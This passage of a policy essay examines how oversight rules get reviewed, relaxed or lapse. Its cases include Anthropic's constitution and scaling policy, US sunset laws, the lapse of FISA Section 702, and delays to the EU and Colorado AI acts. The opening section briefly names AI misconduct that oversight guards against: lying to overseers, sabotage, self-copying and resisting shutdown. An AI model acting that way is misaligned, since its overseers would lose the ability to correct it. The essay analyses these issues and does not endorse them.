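AI developers face a similar choice when they decide how far an AI system should accept human control. Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes how it wants its Claude models to behave, and uses it in their training. The January 2026 version contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties, and otherwise relies mainly on the model's judgment. Anthropic prefers firm rules where mistakes would do severe harm, or where someone might talk the model out of a sound decision.

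Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, and should generally put this before its own wider ethical judgment. The constitution sets this priority for the current period of AI development. Anthropic's reason is that training is imprecise, so a model could have harmful values without knowing it, and people need to be able to find and correct them. Claude may refuse a task or object openly, but it should not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down.

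Anthropic expects to give its models more independence as people gain better grounds for trusting them. It treats giving them power that people could not take back as a much larger step. The document sets no date or test for loosening the priority on oversight. Anthropic both proposes and approves revisions, and no outside body has to agree. It can therefore respond to new research, but it can also loosen the priority on oversight because a competitor has done so.

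If Claude's overseers are incompetent, it can tell them so, but it should not resist a mistaken correction. Anthropic accepts this drawback because a model with bad values might also be convinced that its overseers were wrong. Under the constitution, Claude should stop helping and become passive if its overseers are illegitimate, for example if thieves have stolen the model or Anthropic's staff are bypassing the company's official procedures. Even then, it should not use deception or sabotage, or resist shutdown. The same applies if Anthropic commits extreme misconduct through its official procedures.

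Lawful government pressure on Anthropic is a harder case than theft. The constitution tells Claude to judge whether power is legitimate by how people gained it, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account, and how openly they act. Claude has to apply these broad standards using whatever information its users and overseers choose to give it.

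## Setting the dates and events that start a review

Anthropic's constitution sets no date for reconsidering the priority it gives to human oversight, and the AI Act sets no deadline for deciding whether its computing threshold is still right. People who can change such a rule may leave it alone for years, either because it still works or because nobody has checked. A designer can keep the rule from going unchecked by naming dates or events that require someone to reassess it.

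### Five triggers

Any of five triggers could start a review of the rules at the invented benefits agency.

| Trigger | Data it needs | Who can suppress it | How false alarms arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar date | None to start the review | Whoever funds or schedules reviews | The date arrives although nothing has changed |
| A measured fall in reviewer competence | Regular results from planted errors | Managers who run the tests | Chance, or a harder set of cases |
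| A serious incident | Reports from staff, claimants or developers | Anyone who might take the blame | One shocking case that good oversight could also have missed |
| A new AI capability | Tests of new models | The developer | Better test scores that make no difference to benefit claims |
| A change in who controls the reviewers | Records of appointments, budgets and instructions | A government that acts informally | Routine appointments that leave the work unchanged |

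A review set for a calendar date can start without anyone having to prove that something is wrong. This is useful when the people who hold the evidence don't want a review, but whoever pays for the review can still prevent it. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) describes how scientific panels used to reassess US nutrition standards about every five years. The National Institutes of Health provided core funding until 1995. After that, each review needed its own group of sponsors, and the five-year routine ended.

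By planting errors, the agency can set a numerical trigger for a review, such as a ten-point fall in the percentage that reviewers catch. If each round of tests has a 5% risk of a false alarm and the agency tests every quarter, it will have at least one false alarm in about 19% of years. Requiring two bad rounds in a row reduces this to less than 1%. But it delays the review, and two tests that each detect a real fall 80% of the time will both detect it only 64% of the time. Managers could avoid a review by planting easier errors or by not testing. An outside auditor should therefore choose the cases, and a missed round should start a review by itself.

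American aviation has a strong incident trigger. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident and also examines near misses. In 1974, cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10s, and critics accused the manufacturer, the Federal Aviation Administration and the White House of resisting the board's recommendations. Congress made the board independent the following year. Federal Aviation Administration staff can help with an investigation but have no part in deciding the probable cause.

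Harm from a medicine is easier to miss than a plane crash. McCray and colleagues point out that to report it, a busy doctor has to suspect the drug, question their own choice of treatment, and take the trouble to file a report. Wrongful refusals of benefits are also easy to miss, because many claimants never learn that the agency made a mistake. But even with skilled reviewers, the agency makes 1,475 wrong decisions a year, so a journalist can always find a shocking one. Requiring, say, 50 wrongful refusals with the same cause would keep most isolated cases from triggering a review.

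Developers know about a new capability first and control much of what outsiders learn, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. A capability trigger may also go off too often, because better scores on standard tests may mean little for benefit claims. The agency could run a new round of planted errors after each major AI update, and start a full review of the rules only if the result is bad.

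Appointments and budgets are usually public, so the agency's critics can easily see when a new minister takes over, but informal changes are harder to spot. For example, two former officials described informal reporting from the US AI testing institute to the White House, which would not appear in any list of appointments. If every new appointment triggered a review, reviews would be constant, so a designer might limit the trigger to events such as a reviewer being dismissed before their term ends. Someone the new government did not appoint should conduct the review. Otherwise the trigger would give a hostile government an early opportunity to rewrite the rules.

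### How long to wait between reviews

More frequent reviews catch problems earlier but cost more. Suppose that a review restores the agency's performance, and that the yearly number of extra wrong decisions then rises steadily by *a* for each year since the review. After *T* years, the agency has made *aT*²/2 extra wrong decisions. Let *K* be the cost of a review, expressed as the number of wrong decisions that would do as much harm. The average cost per year is then

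*aT*/2 + *K*/*T*

A longer interval increases the first term and reduces the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

*T* = √(2*K*/*a*)

If *K* is 800 and *a* is 400, the agency should hold a review every two years. If drift is four times as fast, it should hold one every year. The table shows the average yearly cost of other intervals, including the cost of the reviews.

| Interval | Cost when *a* = 400 | Cost when *a* = 1,600 |
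|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| 2 years | 800 | 2,000 |
| 4 years | 1,000 | 3,400 |
| 12 years | 2,467 | 9,667 |

These numbers are invented, and a real agency would have to estimate *a* from its own tests. For example, if the catch rate fell from 80% to 74% in a year and the wrongful-overturn rate rose from 0.5% to 0.6%, the agency would make 395 more mistakes a year. The agency would need about 770 planted errors in each round to reliably detect that six-point fall, so most estimates of *a* will be rough. But an interval twice or half the ideal length costs only 25% more than the ideal one.

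The formula is least useful when performance changes suddenly. Suppose that, about once every five years, a faulty update or a new quota causes 2,000 extra wrong decisions a year until a review corrects it. The average drift is still 400, and a two-year schedule still results in an average loss equivalent to 800 wrong decisions a year. But if the agency could detect and correct each sudden change within a month, the loss would fall to about 193. The agency could then carry out full reviews for about three false alarms every four years before the loss exceeded that of the two-year schedule.

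An agency that relied only on alarms would miss slow changes and any problem that managers concealed, so it should also schedule reviews by calendar date. The formula also assumes that reviews always help. If one review in ten led a hostile government to weaken the rules, causing 3,000 wrong decisions before anyone reversed the change, the average loss per review would rise from 800 to 1,100. The best interval would then be about two years and four months.

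### What happens if nobody acts

A rule with a review clause stays in force if officials miss a deadline or legislators ignore the findings, but a rule with a sunset clause lapses. If a law requiring the benefits agency's reviewers to check every claim lapsed this way, the AI would decide claims alone.

| | The rule continues | The rule lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers are weak | The agency makes 5,850 wrong decisions a year; reviewers keep their role and claimants lose | The agency makes 5,000, so claimants gain |
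| The legislature is deadlocked | Supporters of the existing rule win | Opponents of the rule win without a majority for repeal |
| The government is hostile to oversight | Claimants keep a legal right, though the government can still starve the agency of staff | The government wins by blocking renewal |

With skilled reviewers, the agency makes only 1,475 wrong decisions a year, so a lapse would cause 3,525 more. Each renewal is also another chance for the rule to lapse. If the legislature has an 80% chance of renewing a rule on time on each occasion, the rule has only a 33% chance of surviving five renewals.

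The effects of deadlock and hostility reverse when the expiring law gives the government a power instead of restricting the government. If the agency needs legal permission to let an AI refuse benefits, and that permission expires, a hostile government has to win a vote to keep using the system. This suggests putting sunset clauses on powers and review clauses on protections. But ending a power can also hurt people, for instance if staff working alone make more mistakes than the AI did.

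Gersen argues that temporary laws give the legislature an advantage over the executive. In a study for the Mercatus Center, the economists Brian Baugus and Feler Bose likewise describe sunset reviews as a bargaining tool that legislatures can use to limit executive influence over state agencies. This advantage benefits the public much less when the same party controls both branches and agrees about what it wants.

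A lapse does not have to take effect immediately. The Colorado General Assembly explains that when legislators fail to renew a regulatory agency's functions, the regulation enters a one-year wind-up period. This gives legislators time to correct an accidental lapse, but it also reduces the pressure to act before the deadline.

### Sunset laws in the American states

Colorado enacted the first state sunset law in 1976, and by 1982, 36 states had some version of one. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals* describes the results as mixed, with some states repealing their laws and others changing them substantially. South Dakota suspended its law in 1979, according to The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*. The Mercatus Center reports that by 2014, only three states had never had a sunset law and five had repealed theirs.

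Most Texas state agencies cease to exist on a set date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue them, usually for another 12 years. Before that date, the agency evaluates itself, professional staff publish an independent report, and the public can comment at a hearing. The Sunset Advisory Commission then recommends what the legislature should do. The leaders of the two legislative chambers appoint all 12 commission members, ten of them legislators and two members of the public. The governor appoints none of them but can veto a bill to continue an agency.

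The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) counts 603 reviews of agencies and programmes since 1977. Texas abolished 42 agencies and programmes, about 7% of that number, and consolidated another 54. More often, the reviews changed how agencies work. Since 2001, the legislature has passed 80% of the commission's recommendations for changes in the law. In 2025, it adopted 76% of the recommendations that needed legislation or funding.

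The commission also estimates that its work has produced $17 in savings and extra revenue for every dollar spent on it since 1985, but it has an interest in a high figure. The adoption rate is better evidence that the reviews influence legislators, although some of the commission's members are legislators themselves and may avoid recommending what their colleagues will reject.

An agency can be abolished while its work continues. In 2025, the Texas legislature declined to pass a bill to continue the state's Lottery Commission, which the sunset review had criticised as passive. The commission closed on 1 September, but a separate law moved the lottery to another department and gave it a new expiry date in 2029. Without that law, the outcome would have been much less orderly.

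Texas now asks every agency under review whether it uses AI, how it oversees that use, and how the AI affects its work. That would give someone outside the benefits agency a good chance to check its catch rate. But the interval between reviews is a problem. The Department of Information Resources was reviewed in 2025 and is not due for another review until 2037. With *K* still at 800, the interval formula would give a 12-year wait only if drift added about 11 wrong decisions a year.

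Research on whether sunset laws work often measures how much regulation they remove. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* compares the fifty states and finds that sunset provisions are the most effective way to reduce the amount of state regulation. But that amount falls whether a state removes a useless licence or a needed safeguard. Studies have also combined different kinds of sunset law. The Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?* describes research by the institute's Ryan Quandt, who separates sunsets for agencies, sunsets for rules and sunsets run by the executive. Designers of AI oversight need that distinction because ending an old rule is very different from ending the body that enforces it.

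### The surveillance law that lapsed in 2026

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. Agencies also collect messages that Americans exchange with those people, and critics want officials to obtain a warrant before searching for the Americans' messages. The provision, which Congress enacted in 2008, was due to expire in April 2026. That February, Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) argued that the deadline gave Congress an opportunity for active oversight.

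The deadline forced Congress to debate the law, but Congress passed a series of short extensions. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Republican leaders in the House failed to pass a five-year renewal, then failed to pass the 18-month renewal that President Trump had demanded. Congress then extended the law by ten days. At the end of April, the House passed a three-year renewal, but the Senate declined to take it up. The Washington Times (2026) reported a second short extension. On 5 June, the Senate again voted against considering the three-year bill, by 52 votes to 47.

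Section 702 lapsed on 12 June for the first time since 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026). Surveillance continued nevertheless. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until they expire, and that the surveillance court had reportedly approved a year of collection in March. The agencies can therefore continue until 17 March 2027. In November, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

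*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) described the law as still lapsed on 4 December. Intelligence leaders had asked Congress to restore it, and as of 18 November nobody had decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defence bill. Campaigners opposed including it because legislators might then not get a separate vote on warrants.

The deadline gave opponents of renewal more bargaining power. The House bill included monthly reviews of FBI searches for information about Americans and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, warned the administration that it would get a very different law if it waited for the new Congress. But none of these changes had become law by early December. The court orders gave legislators nine extra months, which prevented an abrupt loss of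 intelligence but also made it easier for them to keep disagreeing.

Part of the dispute was about who would control the surveillance power. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist housing official, to lead the intelligence office temporarily. Section 702 did not require a review when leadership changed, but it happened to expire soon enough for legislators to respond. If Congress had renewed the law for five years a few months earlier, legislators would have needed to pass a new law to restrict it, probably over a presidential veto.

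Legislators also need reliable records to judge whether to renew a power. FBI Director Kash Patel told a hearing that more than 99% of the bureau's searches followed the rules. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary, cites press reports that the court had objected to searches that agencies ran through filtering tools and did not log. The compliance rate would leave out these unlogged searches. A benefits agency could mislead in the same way by leaving some kinds of AI refusal out of its tests.

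### Why planned adaptation is rare

McCray and colleagues looked for American regulators that had found a more orderly way to change their rules. They call it "planned adaptation" when a programme commits in advance to reassess a rule and systematically tries to gather new evidence for that reassessment. They collected 32 candidates, mostly in health, safety and the environment, from an earlier survey of federal agencies, interviews and government-wide reforms.

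They removed more than half of the programmes because they could not confirm that anyone had carried them out or that they had led to substantial changes. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. They removed others because officials had changed rules without gathering evidence about their effects, or had gathered evidence without using it to change the rules. The highway safety regulator, for example, published studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case where it had used them to adjust a rule.

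Five programmes remained, covering air pollution, aviation safety, the safety of medicines, human nutrition and animal nutrition. The search was informal and preliminary, so five out of 32 is not a reliable estimate of how common such programmes are. But between 1978 and the 1990s, four presidents ordered agencies to review old rules, and only George H. W. Bush's 1992 order produced a public account of the results. Even then, one of his senior advisers found it difficult to identify specific changes.

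The air-pollution programme is the most developed. In 1977, Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to review the science behind its main air-quality standards every five years. The agency often missed the deadline, and it started several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to. Still, it completed reviews for six pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others. It changed the standard for airborne particles three times after 1980, as research showed that smaller particles were more closely associated with illness.

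The deadlines also encouraged better research. With the coming reviews in mind, Congress provided extra money for a ten-year research programme on particles. McCray and colleagues argue that researchers and funders have little reason to study a decision that looks permanent, so a promised review can lead to evidence that would not otherwise exist. The agency might still have changed the standards without a timetable, but the lawsuits suggest at least some reviews would have come later.

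Regulators have understandable reasons to resist planned adaptation. Frequent revisions make a rule harder to enforce, because companies can ask why they should comply with something that may soon disappear. Officials also worry about appearing inconsistent, and they have little money to study old decisions while writing new rules. Outsiders don't push hard for reviews either. McCray and colleagues speculate that companies prefer a stable rule to a better one that upsets their plans, and that public-interest groups fear losing repeated disputes to wealthier opponents.

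Planned adaptation, where it exists, has usually come from outside the agency. All five programmes also separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide whether to change the rule. For the benefits agency, an outside auditor would have to test reviewers and publish the results, and the agency or legislature would decide how to respond. Someone should also be able to go to court if the audit is late. This safeguard would be weaker where courts defer to the government on such questions.

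By 2016, people were also considering this approach for newer technologies. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports on a conference that discussed applying it to self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

### Review dates in AI law

The EU's AI Act schedules its reviews mainly by calendar date. Its *Article 112 Evaluation and Review*, cited here from an unofficial copy, requires the European Commission to assess the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices once a year. The Commission must also evaluate the broad areas of high-risk use and the system of supervision by 2 August 2028, report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029, and repeat both every four years. A separate assessment of enforcement is due in 2031.

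The Act entered into force in August 2024, so the Commission should have completed two yearly assessments by December 2026. It must send the findings to the European Parliament and the Council, but Article 112 requires it to publish only the report on the whole Act, not these findings. An outsider may struggle to tell a missed assessment from one that recommended no change. The first of the four-yearly reports is not due until 2028, two years after the Act's first major amendment in July 2026.

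That amendment also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. If the review dates stay the same, the Commission must finish its first evaluation of supervision eight months after those duties begin for one group of systems and on the day they begin for the other, so it will have very little experience to evaluate. The 2029 report can draw on more experience, but by then any weakness may have affected people for over a year.

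Article 112 requires the Commission to pay particular attention to authorities' resources, fines, technical standards and the number of companies entering the market. The list omits how often human overseers catch an AI's errors. The Commission could still examine this, since when proposing amendments it must take into account how AI systems affect health, safety and fundamental rights. But it can do so only if agencies have run suitable tests, which the Act does not expressly require.

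A review date in the law is weak evidence that the review will happen on time or change anything. Schrepel studied eight EU laws but did not count how many review dates the Commission met or how many reviews led to amendments, so the study has no figures to compare with the adoption rates in Texas or the missed deadlines in American air-pollution law.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether and how to update the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. The law also requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks if their yearly revenue is above $500 million (Orzechowski, Touma and colleagues, 2026).

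The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Legislators will not have to follow them, and the existing definitions will stay in force if they do nothing. Some adjustment is automatic, because a developer whose revenue passes $500 million comes under the stricter duties the following year. Applying those duties to a small company with an equally dangerous model would require an amendment.

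Other political decisions may matter more than the annual advice. In December 2025, a presidential order signalled that the federal government wanted to override state AI laws, although the order could not do so by itself. California has also changed dates without waiting for a scheduled review. In October 2025, it postponed a separate law on identifying AI-generated content from January to August 2026.

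The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to an AI medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Congress expressly gave it this power in December 2022. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan may need another review. For example, a plan might let a company retrain software that detects tumours, provided the new version finds at least as many as the old one on a fixed set of scans.

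This approach suits frequent and predictable updates, because the regulator doesn't have to repeat the whole review each time. The FDA completed its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024, which gave manufacturers two years to use it by December 2026. Counting authorised plans would show how often companies and the regulator agreed on future changes, but not whether patients benefited. Finding that out requires evidence from hospitals, where doctors may have as little reason to report a doubtful AI result as a suspected drug reaction.

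The benefits agency could adopt a similar plan, but it would need to test its reviewers as well as the AI. An update that made the AI more accurate would pass any sensible test of the software, but under the break-even rule it could make the same reviewers harmful. The plan could let the agency install the update immediately but limit reviewers to flagged claims until a new test with planted errors showed that they still did more good than harm on unflagged claims.

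## Telling a justified revision from a concession to pressure

A review may end with a proposal to relax a rule, either because the rule no longer suits the conditions or because someone finds it burdensome. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the classic argument for ruling out such changes in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A policy can be the best one to announce but stop being the best one to carry out once people have responded to it, a problem known as time inconsistency. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. People build there anyway because they expect that once the houses exist, the government will prefer building dams to letting them flood, and it does pay for the dams. A law against building on the plain would have prevented this.

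A deadline for AI companies can fail in the same way. Suppose a government gives companies two years to make their systems safe, and the work costs 10 units. If they miss the deadline, the government can enforce the rule or grant a delay. Enforcement takes useful systems out of service, a loss of 30, while a delay exposes people to harm worth 20, so the government will prefer the delay. Companies that expect this have no reason to prepare, and the country loses 20. If the government had no power to grant a delay, the companies would prepare and the country would lose only 10.

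Good intentions do not solve the problem. Nobody in this example is corrupt or foolish, and the official who grants the delay makes the better of the two choices left.

### Rules that nobody can keep

Sometimes companies cannot comply however hard they try, for instance because the technical standards they need are late. Let *q* be the probability that this happens, and suppose companies find out before spending anything. A government with a strict rule that allows no exceptions then loses 30 with probability *q* and 10 otherwise, or 10 + 20*q* on average. A government that can grant delays always loses 20. The strict rule is therefore better only if *q* is below one half.

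A rule that allows a delay only when compliance is impossible has an average loss of 10 + 10*q*, which is lower than under either alternative. If *q* is 0.3, the average loss is 13, compared with 16 under the strict rule and 20 when the government is free to choose. But someone has to distinguish companies that could not comply from companies that did not try. If being unready is enough to get a delay, companies will stop preparing and the loss will return to 20.

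A rule that is impossible to follow can also distort the measurements it depends on. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI report that this was one of Anthropic's arguments for replacing its old safety policy. The company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund think it is better to be honest about such limits than to keep a commitment that nobody will follow.

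The trouble with this reply is that anyone who dislikes a rule can call it impossible. Outsiders need some way to check the claim.

### Six tests of a revision

Suppose the invented benefits agency wants its weaker reviewers to stop checking every claim and check only the flagged ones. Six questions help to judge this or any other revision:

- Did a condition recorded beforehand change? The agency wrote down a catch rate of 80% at the start, and planted errors now show 40%. Without such a record, it could search for whatever change happened to support the decision it wanted.
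- Was the evidence published before the decision? If the agency publishes its test results first, claimants' groups can look for mistakes in them while the answer is still open.
- Does the change address the part that failed? In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline, and its new policy allowed six months between rounds. Anthropic (2026) explains that it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. If haste was the problem, the longer interval addressed it. A delay of three days would not have justified three extra months by itself.
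- Would opposite evidence have moved the rule the other way? An agency might cut reviews when reviewers do badly, because they are useless, and also when they do well, because the system is obviously safe. Its tests would then have no influence on its decision. The American air-quality standards passed this test, since regulators tightened some and relaxed others.
- What protects people in the interim? Claimants might keep a right of appeal to the small skilled team while the agency changes its procedure.
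- Can the change be reversed? The agency can resume full review fairly easily if it keeps its reviewers, but not if it dismisses them.

A revision can fail several of these tests and still be an improvement, because the tests are mostly about how people reached the decision. The agency can learn more about the new rule's effects by trying it before adopting it.

### Running the old and new rules together

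The agency can apply both rules to the same claims and compare the outcomes, which differ only when a reviewer changes the AI's decision on an unflagged claim. With the weaker reviewers, this happens in about 3,440 of 100,000 claims. The new rule is right in 2,640 of them, because it leaves a correct AI decision alone, and the old rule is right in the other 800.

A panel needs to settle only the claims on which the old and new rules disagree. If the new rule is right in 77% of those, the agency needs about 25 of them to have an 80% chance of showing that the new rule is better. It would find that many in about 730 claims, which is less than three days' work. If the agency compared error rates on two separate sets of claims instead, it would need about 2,170 claims in each set and would have to establish the right answer to every one.

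This calculation assumes that reviewers work equally well under both rules. Reviewers with fewer claims to check may check them better, so part of the trial should use a separate team that sees only flagged claims. That requires a larger sample, because the two teams will also disagree about the flagged claims. The agency may also need a larger sample to compare groups of claimants or to detect rare mistakes that do great harm.

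The old rule should decide real claims until the trial ends, except where the panel finds a mistake. When reviewers are weak, the old rule causes 1,840 more wrong decisions a year than the new one, but only about 140 of those would occur during a four-week trial. If the reviewers had kept their skill, adopting the new rule untested would cause 1,160 extra wrong decisions a year until someone noticed.

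The agency should then publish the comparison, including the cases where the old rule did better, and set a date to revisit the decision. It can also keep applying the old rule to a random 1% of claims. If the reviewers recovered their original skill, there would be about 20 disagreements a year in this sample, and the old rule would be right in about 16 of them. Managers would then have evidence for restoring full review.

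In a real emergency, the agency may not have four weeks. It can make a temporary change at once, provided the change lapses on a fixed date unless a trial supports it.

### The EU's delay of its high-risk duties

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), it aims to simplify the Act, reduce the regulatory burden and address "acknowledged implementation challenges". The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* calculates that the duties for listed high-risk uses, such as deciding benefit claims, were delayed by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by 12.

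Some delay was easy to justify. The European Commission explained in its November 2025 proposal that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. The Act had also required the Commission to publish guidelines by February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that these guidelines were still a draft when the amendments appeared in July, nine days before the original start date. A company could reasonably complain that it did not know whether the duties applied to it.

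But the Commission was responsible for those guidelines, and it also proposed the delay. If an institution can postpone a law by failing to prepare for it, its failure to prepare is weak evidence that the law was too demanding. Companies that got ready for August 2026 also spent money earlier than rivals that waited, so everyone has less reason to believe the next deadline will hold.

The Commission's original proposal did better on the fourth test than the final law. It would have started the duties a set time after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were available, and no later than the dates now in the Act. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. These are easier to plan for and prevent the Commission from influencing the start date, but the duties will not start sooner if the standards arrive early.

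The delay is also broader than the late European standards justify. An agency can test its reviewers by planting errors in their queue without waiting for a standard, so lawmakers could have required some testing of human oversight from August 2026 and postponed the rest. They also eased requirements for certain categories of business, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Late standards would explain giving these businesses more time, but not permanently lighter duties.

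The same law tightened some rules by banning two more practices, and it left in place everything that already applied. The National Law Review describes the new bans as covering AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026. A person refused a benefit by an automated system also keeps some rights under the EU's data-protection law, including, in many cases, the right to ask for a human to intervene.

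Lawmakers could restore the earlier approach with another amendment, but they could not recover the lost months. Article 111 of the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design is later changed significantly. Public authorities get a later deadline instead of an exemption. A longer delay therefore exempts more private systems.

The critics who feared for existing protections and saw American pressure behind the revision could be right even though the standards really were late.

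### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before it took effect. The Act was the first comprehensive state law on AI in the United States, and Governor Jared Polis signed it despite expressing reservations, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the campaign group EPIC. Its start date was moved from February 2026 to June, and Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the new date, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

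The new law requires transparency and documentation when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about a person, and it gives that person certain rights. It removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the requirement to assess a system's impact (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

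Colorado was under heavy pressure. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes a federal lawsuit against the original Act, a presidential order challenging state AI laws, and strong criticism from industry. The attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce the Act over the summer, while the state prepared for the new one. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, many people in the technology industry had said that companies would avoid doing business in the state. Goodwin also sees the EU's agreement to postpone its own duties as part of the same worry about overregulation, and other governments can cite that delay to justify their own.

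The revision also shows signs of an ordinary compromise. A bipartisan legislative committee recommended the changes before the legislature voted on them, and consumer advocates took part in the years of negotiation. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the 2024 Act, also sponsored its replacement, which had broad support from both parties.

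Still, nobody could point to a part of the Act that had failed in practice. Companies predicted high costs and supporters predicted less discrimination, but neither group had results. The state could have run a trial in which a few companies carried out the impact assessments and reported the costs and findings. Without assessments, Colorado will also find it harder to learn whether the lighter law is too weak, because the assessments would have provided much of the evidence.

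Until the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, Coloradans have to rely on older laws against discrimination and unfair business practices. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay that date. A later legislature could bring back the old duties by ordinary vote, but it would face the same federal opposition.

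### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required matching safeguards for any model that reached a defined level of dangerous ability. If Anthropic could not provide them or an equivalent temporary measure, it had to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also had to pause the training of equally or more capable models until it could protect them from theft.

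Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the broader promise to hold models back until their risks were acceptable. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company still promises to delay extremely capable models in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker.

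In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons. The first is that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most quick tests, so it could not make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove it was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The second reason is that the federal government had done little about AI safety. The third is that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone, and here Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that the highest standard of protection against theft was not yet possible.

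The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, partly because a pause would have been a credible warning to the world. They came to view it more favourably because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and the old policy already had an escape clause. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

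The escape clause is the best evidence on the first test. A footnote in version 2.2 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic did not claim that this had happened. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, warns that careless developers could overtake a careful one that pauses, but concedes that this danger "has not yet arisen". The company changed the rule because it expected the rule to become too burdensome, as Kydland and Prescott would predict. In its defence, it did so openly and before a particular model was at stake.

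The trouble with thresholds is better documented. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic wrote that one of its AI research thresholds was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out. Version 3.0 did not solve this problem. One of its thresholds is a doubling in the speed of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI doing the research, and Anthropic had revised the wording twice by July. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration covers only well-specified tasks, but the true factor could be 1.5 or 2.5, which shows how easily a measurement can fall on either side of such a line.

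The new policy can become stricter as well as looser. If competitors adopt better safeguards, Anthropic has to make a significant effort to match them when the cost is comparable. The old policy started with strict requirements that Anthropic could relax if others did less, while the new one starts with weaker requirements and adds to them if others do more or if Anthropic has a clear lead. Anthropic decides whether the evidence about its competitors is strong enough, so it could easily find reasons to leave its requirements unchanged.

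Existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse stayed in place. The board can restore the old promise if the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose it. Later revisions have both strengthened and weakened oversight. In April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults about the policy, gained the power to demand an external review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic reduced the group with access to the complete reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

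On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, although no rule required it to. It also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company called the delay a proactive step and denied that a safety or security problem had caused it. The pause shows that a company can stop without having promised to. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so the pause is much weaker evidence of whether the company would stop when stopping was very costly.

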